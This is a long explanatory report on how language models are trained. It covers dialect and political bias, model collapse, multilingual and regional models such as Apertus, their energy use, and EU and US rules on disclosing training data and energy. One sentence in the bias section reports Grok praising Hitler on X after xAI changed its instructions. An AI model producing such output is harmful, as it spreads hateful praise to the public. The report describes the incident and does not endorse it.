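Agarwal and colleagues worry about a loop in which text written with a model's help goes online and later models train on it. Such text is already going online. In a 2024 study, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff estimated that over 5% of new English Wikipedia articles that August contained substantial machine-written text. Kobak and colleagues estimated from changes in vocabulary that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024 were written with a language model's help.

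In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues trained successive generations of a small model, each on the previous one's output. Rare kinds of text disappeared first, and eventually the output was nonsense, an outcome they called "model collapse". Keeping a tenth of the original human text in each round made the decline much smaller. Gerstgrasser and colleagues then showed that adding machine-written text to the human text, rather than replacing the human text with it, avoided the collapse.

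A toy calculation shows what this means for a minority form of English. Let m be the fraction of the next corpus that models wrote, and k the rate at which a model uses the form compared with its training text:

next share = (1 − m) × share in human writing + m × k × current share

Suppose the form makes up 25% of human writing and models use it 80% as often as their training text does. If models write 30% of each new corpus, the share falls to 23.5% and eventually settles at about 23%. If they write all of it, the share falls to 20%, then 16%, then about 13%, and keeps falling. A steady supply of human writing therefore limits the decline, as long as people don't start copying the models.

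For British English, k seems to be close to 1, since the models' answers are about as American as the corpora. African American English is more at risk because models rarely write it unless asked. If k were zero and models wrote 30% of the corpus, its share would fall by 30% and then stop falling. Developers don't publish how much machine-written web text they train on, so outsiders can't put real numbers into the formula.

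### Where the skew comes from

The dialect prejudice seems to come mainly from pretraining text. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. On a favourability scale from −2 to 2, the words linked with African Americans when the group was named rose from −0.22 to 1.05. The score for words linked with the dialect hardly changed, from −1.15 to −1.03.

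GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 differ in more than feedback training, so *Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral before and after giving them that training. Three training methods left the dialect associations much the same, and so did feedback data translated into African American English. Llama 3's associations were less one-sided than those in Hofmann's study, linking the dialect with both very good and very bad traits. These training runs were tiny by commercial standards, so they don't prove that post-training can't remove the prejudice.

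Post-training may add to models' dialect bias. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, cite work by Mire and colleagues which found that reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during post-training, were about 4% less accurate on African American English and often scored it lower. The preference for American English also grew in each of the five model families that Nayeem and Rafiei tested before and after post-training, although that comparison can't show which part of post-training was responsible.

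The political opinions in models' answers depend more on post-training. In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with American opinion polls. Models trained without human feedback gave answers closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate views, while the answers of OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closest to those of liberal, well-educated and richer people. Rozado (2024) gave 11 political tests to 24 chatbots, and most scored left of centre. Models without post-training averaged near the centre, but their answers were often incoherent.

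OpenAI's standards probably influenced the viewpoints of its GPT models more than its annotators' nationalities did. The company wrote the annotators' instructions and selected annotators partly for their agreement with its own researchers. When it surveyed the people who rated answers for InstructGPT, nearly all of the 19 who replied had a degree, which fits Santurkar's result. But 22% were Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi, compared with 17% American, and the GPT models don't resemble the Philippines or Bangladesh in values surveys. The choice of raters still matters. In the PRISM project, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated conversations with 21 models, and the models' ranking changed with where the raters lived.

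A company can also change the views a model expresses without retraining it. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in posts on X after xAI changed the chatbot's instructions. xAI apologised, blamed the instructions rather than the underlying model, and removed them.

### What developers have tried

Developers have focused mostly on political bias. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its GPT-5 models scored 30% lower for bias than their predecessors on about 500 test questions, and that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. The company wrote its own definition of bias and began with questions in American English, so the results are little evidence of how the models handle Indian or Nigerian politics.

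In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 people, all of them American, to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. A model trained on the resulting principles showed less bias on a standard test of nine kinds of social stereotype than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and it was equally capable.

The best attempts to reduce dialect bias come from universities and have had mixed results. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. When the model scored one tweet at a time, the training narrowed the gap for about half of the 12 traits but widened it for others. The training was less reliable when the model compared the two versions directly. Telling the model to be fair sometimes worked better, but the effect varied with the wording and between runs.

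## Models built for languages other than English

A team that wants a better model for Tagalog or Swahili has three options. It can train one model on many languages at once. It can take an existing model trained mostly on English and continue pretraining it on text in the target language. Or it can train a new model from scratch for one language or region.

Continued training is the cheapest approach for the team doing it, because someone else has already paid for the base model. By the arithmetic used earlier for Claude, the Japanese examples below took roughly 2,400 to 9,400 hours on an H100 chip. A small team can manage that if it has some tens of billions of tokens of good text. Training from scratch takes a full pretraining team and, for a good general model, hundreds of billions of tokens or more. A large multilingual model needs the most computing, text and people, and the report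 on Switzerland's Apertus has about 100 authors. All three approaches also need people who speak the language to judge the quality of the text and the model's answers.

### Why languages compete for capacity

The languages in a multilingual model share a fixed number of parameters. Sharing helps where languages have something in common, but each added language leaves less capacity for the others. Past some point, adding languages makes the model perform worse on the existing ones, which researchers call the "curse of multilinguality".

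Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured this in 774 training experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They fitted a formula for the loss in each language, where K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens per language:

loss = floor + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β

The floor is the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove. The positive exponent on K, the number of languages, means that adding languages uses up model capacity. The small negative exponent means that each language needs slightly less text, because the model also learns from the others. To quadruple the number of languages without worsening performance in any of them, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. This takes about 3.8 times the computation, though each language needs 32% less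 text.

The formula assumes equal amounts of text in every language, which no real corpus has. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (Dag, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic proportions and went from 50 languages to 200. Restoring the average quality of the original 50 took 1.92 times the computation, but 32 of them were still worse than before. Preventing losses in all 50 took 2.32 times the computation. A developer who reports only an average can therefore hide losses in most of the languages.

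They also tested mixture-of-experts models, which, like Switch-C, add capacity with little extra computation by storing many blocks of parameters and using only a few for each token. Going from 12 languages to 200 raised the loss in the original 12 by 0.080 in an ordinary model and by 0.014 in one with 32 experts. The extra parameters still take up memory, and most of these models were tiny, with at most 590 million parameters in use at a time.

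More text alone may not help a model handle more languages. In *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026), which tested only the rewriting of informal spellings in standard form, a model of fixed size did best with two or three languages and got worse with more, even when the amount of text grew with the number of languages. This limit may not be fundamental, though. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents meanings only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of languages, so going from 100 languages to 1,000 should take no more extra space than going from 10 to 100. Real models still show a penalty, presumably because current training methods waste some of the space.

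A model's performance in a language also depends on which other languages it is trained on. In experiments by Longpre and colleagues, English was among the five most helpful training partners for 19 of 30 languages, and pairs of languages did better together when they shared a script. Urdu and Pashto interfered with every other language tested.

### Continued training or a fresh start

Takase and Honda concluded that continued training has no cost advantage over training from scratch. They compared four Japanese adaptations of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with models whose developers had used a lot of Japanese from the beginning. As a measure of cost they multiplied the number of parameters by the number of tokens. The last column here averages their three tests of Japanese culture, with the base model's score in brackets:

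| Model | Parameters | Japanese tokens in the base model (estimated) | Japanese tokens added | Culture score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swallow (from Llama 3.1) | 8 billion | 274 billion | 210 billion | 69.8 (43.3) |
| ABEJA (from Qwen 2.5) | 32 billion | 144 billion | 70 billion | 68.0 (53.7) |
| ELYZA (from Qwen 2.5) | 32 billion | 144 billion | 20 billion | 61.7 (53.7) |
| Bakeneko (from Qwen 2.5) | 32 billion | 144 billion | 18 billion | 55.7 (56.0) |
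| Sarashina 2.2 (from scratch) | 3 billion | | 2,339 billion (estimated) | 67.4 |
| LLM-jp 3.1 (from scratch) | 13 billion | | 911 billion (estimated) | 67.1 |

When the researchers plotted culture scores against the logarithm of the cost of training on Japanese, the adapted models followed roughly the same line as the others. The fit is loose (R² = 0.57), the models come from different companies and had different post-training, and Japanese is only one language.

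Continued training is still much cheaper for anyone who can download Llama for free, because the total computation includes training that Meta or Alibaba had already done on Japanese text. Swallow's developers had to train only on their own 210 billion Japanese tokens, which took about 10²² operations, plus whatever other text they mixed in. Sarashina's developers used about 2 × 10²³ operations, some 20 times as many, for a slightly lower culture score. But a strong English model needs more than a small amount of local text, since Bakeneko's 18 billion tokens brought no gain on culture.

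Continued training can also harm a model's performance. On maths questions in Japanese, ABEJA's score fell from 76.0% to 32.8%. It scored 83.2% on the same questions when made to reason in English, so it could still do the maths.

Longpre and colleagues got a partly contrary result. They trained models of 2 billion parameters in eight languages, from scratch or starting from a multilingual model. Starting from the multilingual model worked better up to somewhere between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language, and training from scratch worked better beyond that. They counted only the new training, which is what matters to a team with a free base model. The crossover rises with model size, and on their fit it would be around 350 to 700 billion tokens for a model of 8 billion parameters. Few languages have that much text, so for most languages continued training is the realistic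 choice.

Local text remains hard to replace. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) tested about 80 models, including Greek, Arabic, Persian and Polish adaptations. After separating knowledge from general skill in a language, it reports that nearly all the models were better able to access their knowledge of local culture when questioned in the local language.

### What Apertus achieved

Apertus is the most ambitious public attempt to train one model on many languages. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich built it with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they trained it on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. They applied quality filters to only 20 languages with plenty of text and kept nearly everything in the rest, because there was so little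 of it. Post-training covered 149 languages, so the figure of 1,811 is a better guide to the model's training data than to the languages it can use well.

The team went further than most in respecting websites' refusals. It ranked websites by how much text they supplied, took the top million in English and the top million in other languages, and fetched their robots.txt files in January 2025. If a site refused AI crawlers by then, the team deleted its text from every crawl back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the others. Where the team couldn't fetch a file, it kept the text. A site as small as the Manila jewellery designer's probably wouldn't make the top million, in which case the team wouldn't check for her refusal. The team also left about 2% of tokens out of the loss calculation, which makes it much harder for the model to memorise passages word for word,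 the problem that led to OpenAI's court defeat in Munich.

Training the 70-billion-parameter model took about 6 million GPU-hours. The developers estimate that the chips used 5 GWh of electricity, all from hydropower, which is about four times GPT-3's total.

The results were mixed. The table compares models before post-training, and both rivals were about a year older than Apertus:

| Test | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
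|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA (cause and effect, in several languages) | 69.8 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Global-MMLU (exam questions) | 58.2 | 69.8 | 77.0 |
| INCLUDE (local exams in 44 languages) | 57.0 | 64.1 | 69.7 |
| SwitzerlandQA (Swiss knowledge) | 60.2 | 68.6 | 72.7 |

Apertus scored lower than an American and a Chinese model on questions about Switzerland, even though it was trained on about five times as much non-English text as Llama 3.1, if the estimates of Llama's data are right. This seems at odds with the Japanese result, and suggests that a larger share of local text isn't enough if the text or the training method is weaker. The refusals are unlikely to be the main cause, since they reduced performance only slightly in the small experiment by Fan and colleagues.

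These tables leave out the best commercial models. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated that the model was about two years behind them at launch (Ibrahim, 2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). One of the project's leaders says the model "is not about competing with frontier models" (EPFL, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*).

### Aya, SEA-LION, InkubaLM and Sarvam

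In early 2024 the Canadian company Cohere released Aya 101, which covered 101 languages. Aya 23, released a few months later, covered only 23 so that each could have more of the model's capacity, and Aya Expanse kept to that number. Cohere reported that Aya Expanse answered people's questions in those languages better than several open models did, including the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, with another AI model judging the answers.

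AI Singapore trained the first version of SEA-LION, its government-funded model, from scratch in 2023 for 11 languages used in Southeast Asia. It has since mostly adapted other developers' models, including Llama, Gemma and, more recently, Apertus.

In Africa, the constraint on building language models is a shortage of text. Lelapa AI, a South African company, trained InkubaLM in 2024 on 2.4 billion tokens, of which 1.9 billion were in Swahili, Yoruba, Hausa, isiZulu and isiXhosa. One pass through that corpus would take about four hours on a single H100 GPU.

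| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations (parameters × tokens × 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InkubaLM | 2024 | 0.4 billion | 2.4 billion | 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| SEA-LION, first version | 2023 | 7 billion | 980 billion | 4 × 10²² |
| Aya Expanse | 2024 | 32 billion | not published | |
| Apertus | 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ |

Most of the Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Apertus took perhaps a fifteenth of that number, and InkubaLM less than a millionth.

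In recent comparisons, general models have mostly done better than models built for particular languages. In *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), a test of factual knowledge about India, Google's Gemma 4 31B beat Sarvam 30B, an Indian model, in all ten languages. It led by 13.5 points in English and by 17.4 to 28.3 points in the Indian languages, with the widest gap in Hindi. An older Gemma model marked the answers, which may have favoured Gemma 4. Sarvam 30B is also a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, but a model built for India should still have done better in Hindi.

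In *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a test of regional knowledge in local languages, all four frontier models beat every downloadable one, and Gemma 4 31B finished 12.4 points behind the leader. Frontier models also scored 14.5 points lower on average on facts found mainly in local sources than on widely documented regional facts, a gap that a regional project could hope to fill. African languages still rank last for every model analysed in the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), and commercial models tend to beat open ones.

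### Who owns community data, and who gets paid

People have to write, translate or record data for languages with little text on the web. Masakhane began as a network of volunteers, and its 2020 paper on machine translation covered more than 30 African languages. Contributors were often credited on a paper instead of being paid, though grants have funded some later datasets. In African Next Voices, a related effort, universities recorded 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages with a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation, or about $240 per hour.

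Aya used unpaid work on a larger scale, with about 3,000 volunteers in 119 countries contributing some 204,000 question-and-answer examples in 65 languages. If each took ten minutes, the work would have taken 34,000 hours, nearly three times what OpenAI bought from Sama. The volunteers chose to take part and knew what the data was for, which many annotators in Nairobi did not. Cohere released the dataset for anyone to use, but allowed only non-commercial use of the Aya 23 and Expanse models.

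Community data often has an open licence, which lets OpenAI and Google train on it without paying. Some speakers may want this, if it improves the chatbots they already use, but others want something in return. The Nwulite Obodo licence, which African legal researchers drafted, lets people in developing countries use a dataset freely but requires users in rich countries to share the benefits. Enforcing it would be difficult, because outsiders can rarely show what a model was trained on.

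### More languages, more training runs

Bender and colleagues objected to the carbon emissions of large models and to the lack of models for Dhivehi and Sudanese Arabic. These objections are in tension because every separate model requires another training run. The extent of the tension depends on the size of the models.

The best-documented case is Noor, a set of four Arabic models with up to 13 billion parameters, which a state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi developed with the French company LightOn. Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues (2022) added up the whole project's emissions in *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor*. The paper first appeared at a workshop in May 2022, so its figures describe the hardware and models of that time, although a preprint server dates it October 2026.

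| Source | Electricity (MWh) | Tonnes CO2e |
|---|---|---|
| Training the four models | 41.6 | 23.8 |
| Flights | | 6.4 |
| Storing and moving data | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Experiments and text processing | 13.1 | 1.6 |
| Laptops and screens | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Total | 59.1 | 36.5 |

Four scientists each made three return trips between Paris and Abu Dhabi, and those flights caused 18% of the emissions. Storage emitted more than twice as much as the experiments while using about a quarter of the electricity. The data was stored in Bahrain, where the team assumed emissions of 1.19 kg per kilowatt-hour, while most of the experiments ran in Luxembourg, at 0.06 kg. The total excludes emissions from manufacturing the chips.

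Lakim and colleagues calculate that running everything in France would have cut the total to 14.9 tonnes, but their own inputs imply a lower figure. At 0.056 kg per kilowatt-hour, 59.1 MWh produces 3.3 tonnes, and the flights bring the total to 9.7 tonnes.

They also estimated that the largest model uses 26 joules for each token it generates. At that rate, generating about 3 billion tokens, or 10 million answers of 300 tokens, would use as much electricity as training the model. They assumed it handles one request at a time, so a busy service would have to generate more tokens to reach that total.

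A project like Noor for each of a hundred languages would emit about 3,650 tonnes in total, around 2% of Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4. That would be hard to object to on climate grounds, but a model of Noor's size falls far short of what people now expect from a chatbot. A hundred training runs the size of Apertus's would use 500 GWh, compared with Epoch's estimate of 310 GWh for Grok 4, and the resulting models would still be less capable than the leading ones.

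By the formula of Longpre and colleagues, sharing one model among languages saves little electricity. A model for four languages takes about 3.8 times the computation of a model for one, compared with 4 times for four separate models. Sharing mainly reduces the amount of text needed in each language, which is essential for small languages. However, the formula covers only the prediction of text, and a shared model has to learn arithmetic or programming only once, so its real advantage is probably larger.

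Adapting an existing model uses the least additional energy. Training on Swallow's 210 billion Japanese tokens would take about 9 MWh on H100 chips, less than a quarter of the energy used to train Noor. The conflict is therefore mild for a community that will build on an existing model, but serious for a country that insists on training a large one of its own.

### Who uses them

Apertus had passed four million downloads by September 2026, and its community manager knew of at least 70 deployments and more than 100 adapted versions, according to Ibrahim. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since a single download may serve a short test or a whole government office. Petersen describes a more public use in *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*. The Zurich agency Liip tested Apertus for a service that answers citizens' questions but has not yet used it for any client.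 Liip's main complaint was that answers strayed from the sources they were supposed to rely on.

Good figures on which chatbots Swahili or Bengali speakers use are hard to find, but indirect evidence suggests that most people choose general-purpose ones. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. Given the test results, choosing a general-purpose chatbot is sensible for most purposes.

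Regional models seem to do better with institutions that have a particular reason to want them. AI Singapore chose Apertus partly because researchers can see exactly what it was trained on. *Lia Rumantscha*, an October 2026 article named after the umbrella organisation for Romansh speakers, reports that Apertus has become much better at translating into Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, with help from the organisation's translation system. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate official documents on its own computers. Its migration office handles personal papers in several languages, so good translation that keeps those papers in-house matters more to it than the best mathematics score.

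## Rules on disclosing energy use and training data

Most estimates of a language model's energy use or training data depend on records that the developer holds and outsiders have to guess at. Only xAI knows how many GPU-hours it used to train Grok 4, for example, and only Google knows whether its models learned from Like Company's articles. Governments have therefore mostly responded by requiring disclosure. This also suits legislators, who can agree that a company should reveal its electricity use without agreeing on how much is too much. But a disclosure rule changes little unless the figures reach somebody who can understand them and act on them.

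### Four duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has some of the broadest disclosure rules. They apply to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Since 2 August 2025, a company offering a new general-purpose model in the EU has had the four duties set out in the European Commission's *Article 53*. The Commission's AI Office supervises compliance.

| Document | Who sees it | Main contents |
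|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Computing, energy, training time, origin of the data, checks for bias |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Those companies | What the model can do, how to integrate it, type and origin of the data |
| Copyright policy | The developer need not publish it | How the developer respects owners' refusals |
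| Summary of training content | Everyone | Types and main sources of data |

The AI Act requires developers to disclose energy use only in the technical documentation, which must include the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Developers who don't know the figure can estimate it from the computing used, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Energy and resource efficiency*.

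The wording doesn't specify whether "consumption" means training, inference or both. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 is more specific. On its form, developers are asked to report the electricity used in training, in megawatt-hours and to at least two significant figures, and how they calculated it. For inference, they are asked only how much computation the model needs on a benchmark task. Officials who requested xAI's figure could therefore find out whether training Grok 4 took 172 GWh or 310 GWh, but they couldn't disclose it to the public.

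The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from its technical documentation requirements unless they pose "systemic risk", which it presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Training Apertus, an open-source model, took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, so its developers did not have to record its energy use, though they published a figure of 5 GWh.

The Commission has also paid for a study of how to measure AI's energy use in training and inference. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the results could support an energy and emissions label. A public label would be a bigger change than the existing duty, but it is still only a possibility.

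The code is more demanding on copyright. Developers who sign its copyright chapter promise to obey robots.txt, not to bypass paywalls, and to exclude websites that courts or authorities have identified as persistently infringing copyright. They must also give copyright owners a way to complain. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only its safety chapter, but both still have to meet the Act's requirements.

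### What the official template asks for

Of the four documents, only the summary of training content is public. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets its format. Developers must cover every stage from pretraining to post-training and describe public datasets, licensed data, crawled pages, users' conversations, synthetic text and data made by people.

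Developers report the amount of training data only in broad ranges. For text, the ranges are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. InkubaLM and the first SEA-LION would fall in the same range, although SEA-LION's developers used 400 times as much text. Developers describe the languages in their own words and don't have to give each language's share of the data. To protect trade secrets, the Commission doesn't require them to disclose the exact mixture of sources.

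The most useful item is a list of the top 10% of domains the developer crawled, which it must rank by how much content it took from each. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If a large developer crawled 40 million domains, its list would include 4 million and probably cover most of the crawled text.

Even a complete list would have a large gap, because it would omit sites whose text reached the model only through Common Crawl. The Commission counts Common Crawl as a public dataset, and developers only have to list domains that they crawled themselves or had crawled for them. The Commission recommends but does not require that developers tell owners of unlisted sites, on request, whether they used the sites' content.

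### Reading the summary for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) the day before the model went on sale in the EU. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) uses the same form for the latest version of the Apertus model.

| Question | GPT-6 Astra | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
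| How much text? | More than 10 trillion tokens | 17 trillion tokens |
| Which languages? | "Strong English coverage", EU languages and others | Over 1,000 languages |
| What share for each language? | Not given | Not given |
| Which public text datasets? | Common Crawl | FineWeb-2, DCLM-Edu, Nemotron-CC and others, with links |
| Which crawled websites? | Categories such as "legal and government resources" | Not given |
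| Licensed data? | Ticked "other" | None |
| Users' conversations? | Yes, subject to opt-outs | None |

OpenAI's answer on languages would be true whether the corpus was 50% English or 93% English, as GPT-3's was. A Swahili speaker can't tell whether the model was trained on a hundred million words of Swahili or a billion. OpenAI voluntarily published more than this in 2020. The Swiss National AI Institute doesn't give percentages either, but it links to the datasets, so anyone with enough storage can work out each language's share.

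OpenAI used Common Crawl, so the designer can search Common Crawl's public index for her site. If a site's robots.txt file refuses OpenAI's own crawler, GPTBot, OpenAI also tries to apply that refusal to the public web datasets it uses. A rule for GPTBot may therefore do more to keep her older pages out of a future OpenAI model than her rule for CCBot, which only stops Common Crawl from making new copies.

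The owner of a web page can't find out whether OpenAI trained a model on it, because OpenAI doesn't say which of Common Crawl's many snapshots it used or which pages its filters removed. The European Commission's template for disclosing training data calls for domain names, but OpenAI gives only types of website. The Commission's wording may have encouraged this, because its notice describes a summary "in a summarised narrative form" while the template clearly calls for a list.

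Some answers are hard to interpret. OpenAI dates its crawling from about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, so either somebody else collected the earliest pages or the date refers to something other than the crawl. On commercial licences, the template offers only "yes" and "no", but OpenAI added a third box and wrote that its partnerships may include access to archives, among other things. This answer does not disclose the company's deal with News Corp.

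The Swiss form has gaps too. It has "yes" ticked for crawlers and for synthetic data but gives no details of either in those sections. Publishing the data makes up for much of this.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office had no power to enforce these duties, and few large companies published a summary. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found no meaningful summary for GPT-5, Gemini 3 or Mistral's 3-series models. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found five summaries in a search up to 12 January 2026, none from a major provider.

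Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Companies have until August 2027 to provide a training data summary for models that were on the market before August 2025. In 2026, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems but let enforcement of the disclosure duties start on time.

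The number of summaries rose quickly as a result. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 on 7 August. By early December the Dublin group's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80, though some were for older Microsoft models. It also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6.

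Quality has improved much less. The lab grades each summary on transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and usefulness (whether somebody could act on it), using a checklist of 242 items:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad (Pleias) | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
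| DeepSeek V4 | D+ | D+ |

The graders want more disclosure and wrote their own criteria, so a company could dispute the difference between a C and a D. But some faults are plain. In August the lab had found no provider that named the websites it crawled, and some of the summaries were hard to find.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Companies whose models pose systemic risk got additional questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked leading developers about copyright as well as security. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers. Through complaints, people outside a company can draw attention to a bad summary of its training data.

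Requests for information are an early step, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted in October that the Commission had already faced criticism for slow and under-resourced enforcement. How useful the summaries are will probably depend on whether the AI Office accepts categories in place of domain names. If it does, companies that now publish more will have little reason to continue.

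### California's training data law

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022, if Californians can use them. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. They have to cover twelve points, including:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the approximate number of data points
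- whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material
- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- when the developer collected it, and whether collection continues
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

Some of these questions are more direct than the EU's. For instance, a developer has to address whether its data includes copyrighted work. But California doesn't require developers to report languages or list domains, and it provides no official form. The law also sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to sue under its general law against unfair business practices, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

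OpenAI and Anthropic have used the latitude in disclosure rules to post short pages that describe their training data by broad type, such as public web pages, licensed material and data from users. A website owner could learn from such a page that the company trains on public websites and that some of the text is under copyright, but could have assumed both already. The page doesn't show whether a particular site was included or how much of the data was in a given language, such as Tagalog.

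xAI sued to block the law at the end of December 2025. It argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets, which it called a taking of its property without compensation, and that compulsory disclosure violated its freedom of speech. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that details of a dataset could in principle be a trade secret, but xAI had not shown that it used unusual datasets or cleaned them in an unusual way. The ruling was preliminary, so a company with more specific evidence might still do better.

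### Rules for data centres

Rules for data centres apply to buildings rather than models. Since 2024, EU law has required operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report every year on their electricity, water, waste heat and renewable power. About 350 H100 chips with their servers would reach that threshold, so every major AI site in the EU is well above it. But the EU's public database gives only totals for countries and for the EU as a whole, and the Commission keeps figures for individual sites confidential, so people living beside a data centre can't use the database to find out how much water it takes.

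The United States has no equivalent national register, so Dominici's team had to compile its own list of sites. In 2026 the federal Energy Information Administration announced pilot surveys of data centres in three regions. California's legislature passed a bill in 2025 requiring data centres to report their water use, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, writing that he was reluctant to impose rigid reporting rules before understanding their effect on businesses and consumers.

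American states have done more to regulate who pays for the grid. Virginia's regulator approved a new class of contract, starting in 2027, for customers of the utility Dominion Energy that use 25 megawatts or more. For 14 years, these customers must pay for at least 85% of the power-line capacity they reserve and 60% of the generating capacity. A data centre that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 50 will still pay for 85 megawatts of power-line capacity and 60 of generation. Ohio adopted a similar rule earlier, and Oregon passed a law in 2025 that puts users above 20 megawatts in a separate customer class.

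A 2025 Texas law tries to discourage speculative requests to connect to the grid. Anyone asking to connect 75 megawatts or more must pay at least $100,000 for the initial study and disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in the state. The grid operator can also make new sites of this size cut their electricity use in an emergency.

Federal policy mainly aims to speed up data-centre construction. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to shorten environmental reviews for large data centres and the power supplies they need. That October the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to write national connection rules under which users drawing more than 20 megawatts would pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they cause. In December the commission separately ordered the grid operator PJM to set clear terms for data centres built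 beside power stations.

Limits on construction come mostly from local and national governments. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting data centre proposals for a year. Maine's legislature passed a statewide pause on large sites in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Germany's 2023 energy efficiency law set a maximum PUE of 1.2 for data centres opening from July 2026. Ireland, where data centres use more than a fifth of the country's electricity, decided in December 2025 that new ones must provide generators or batteries to match their demand and get most of their power from new Irish renewables. Campaigners want an immediate moratorium on large data centres across Europe, according to Beyond Fossil Fuels' *Data centres and AI at COP31* (2026), but no EU rule imposes one.

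These measures affect costs and pollution more directly than a report does, and they don't require anyone to know which model a data centre is running. But they leave the model's footprint unknown, because a developer may train a model in one state and serve it from several others, and each state's regulator has information only about the data centres in that state.

### The Antalya pledge

The newest international measure, COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, is voluntary. Türkiye, the host of the COP31 climate talks, launched it with the UN's telecommunications agency on 16 November 2026. Signatories promise to power AI more cleanly, design and buy it responsibly, support measuring its environmental effects, and help poorer countries use AI for climate action.

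According to ITU (2026), the telecommunications agency, signatories "commit to measurable actions", but the text contains no targets. It describes its objectives as "voluntary and non-prescriptive" and states that they "create no new obligations". Governments can make further commitments by ticking boxes in an annex. One of these commits them only to "progressively request" energy and environmental data from AI companies, using international standards.

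Ninety signatories, including nine countries, had endorsed the COP31 AI pledge at its launch, according to *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026). South Korea was the only large AI user among the countries, and Alibaba was the only big technology company among the signatories. The United States government did not attend the talks. Google, Microsoft, Meta and NVIDIA did not answer questions about the pledge, and Amazon pointed to its own climate targets.

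In *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026), the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, called for accountability to back up the pledge's climate ambition. The pledge is open for signature until COP32 at the end of 2027, and signatories can review progress at each conference until 2030. Those reviews could be useful if governments bring figures to them. So far, few of the companies that use the most electricity for AI have signed.

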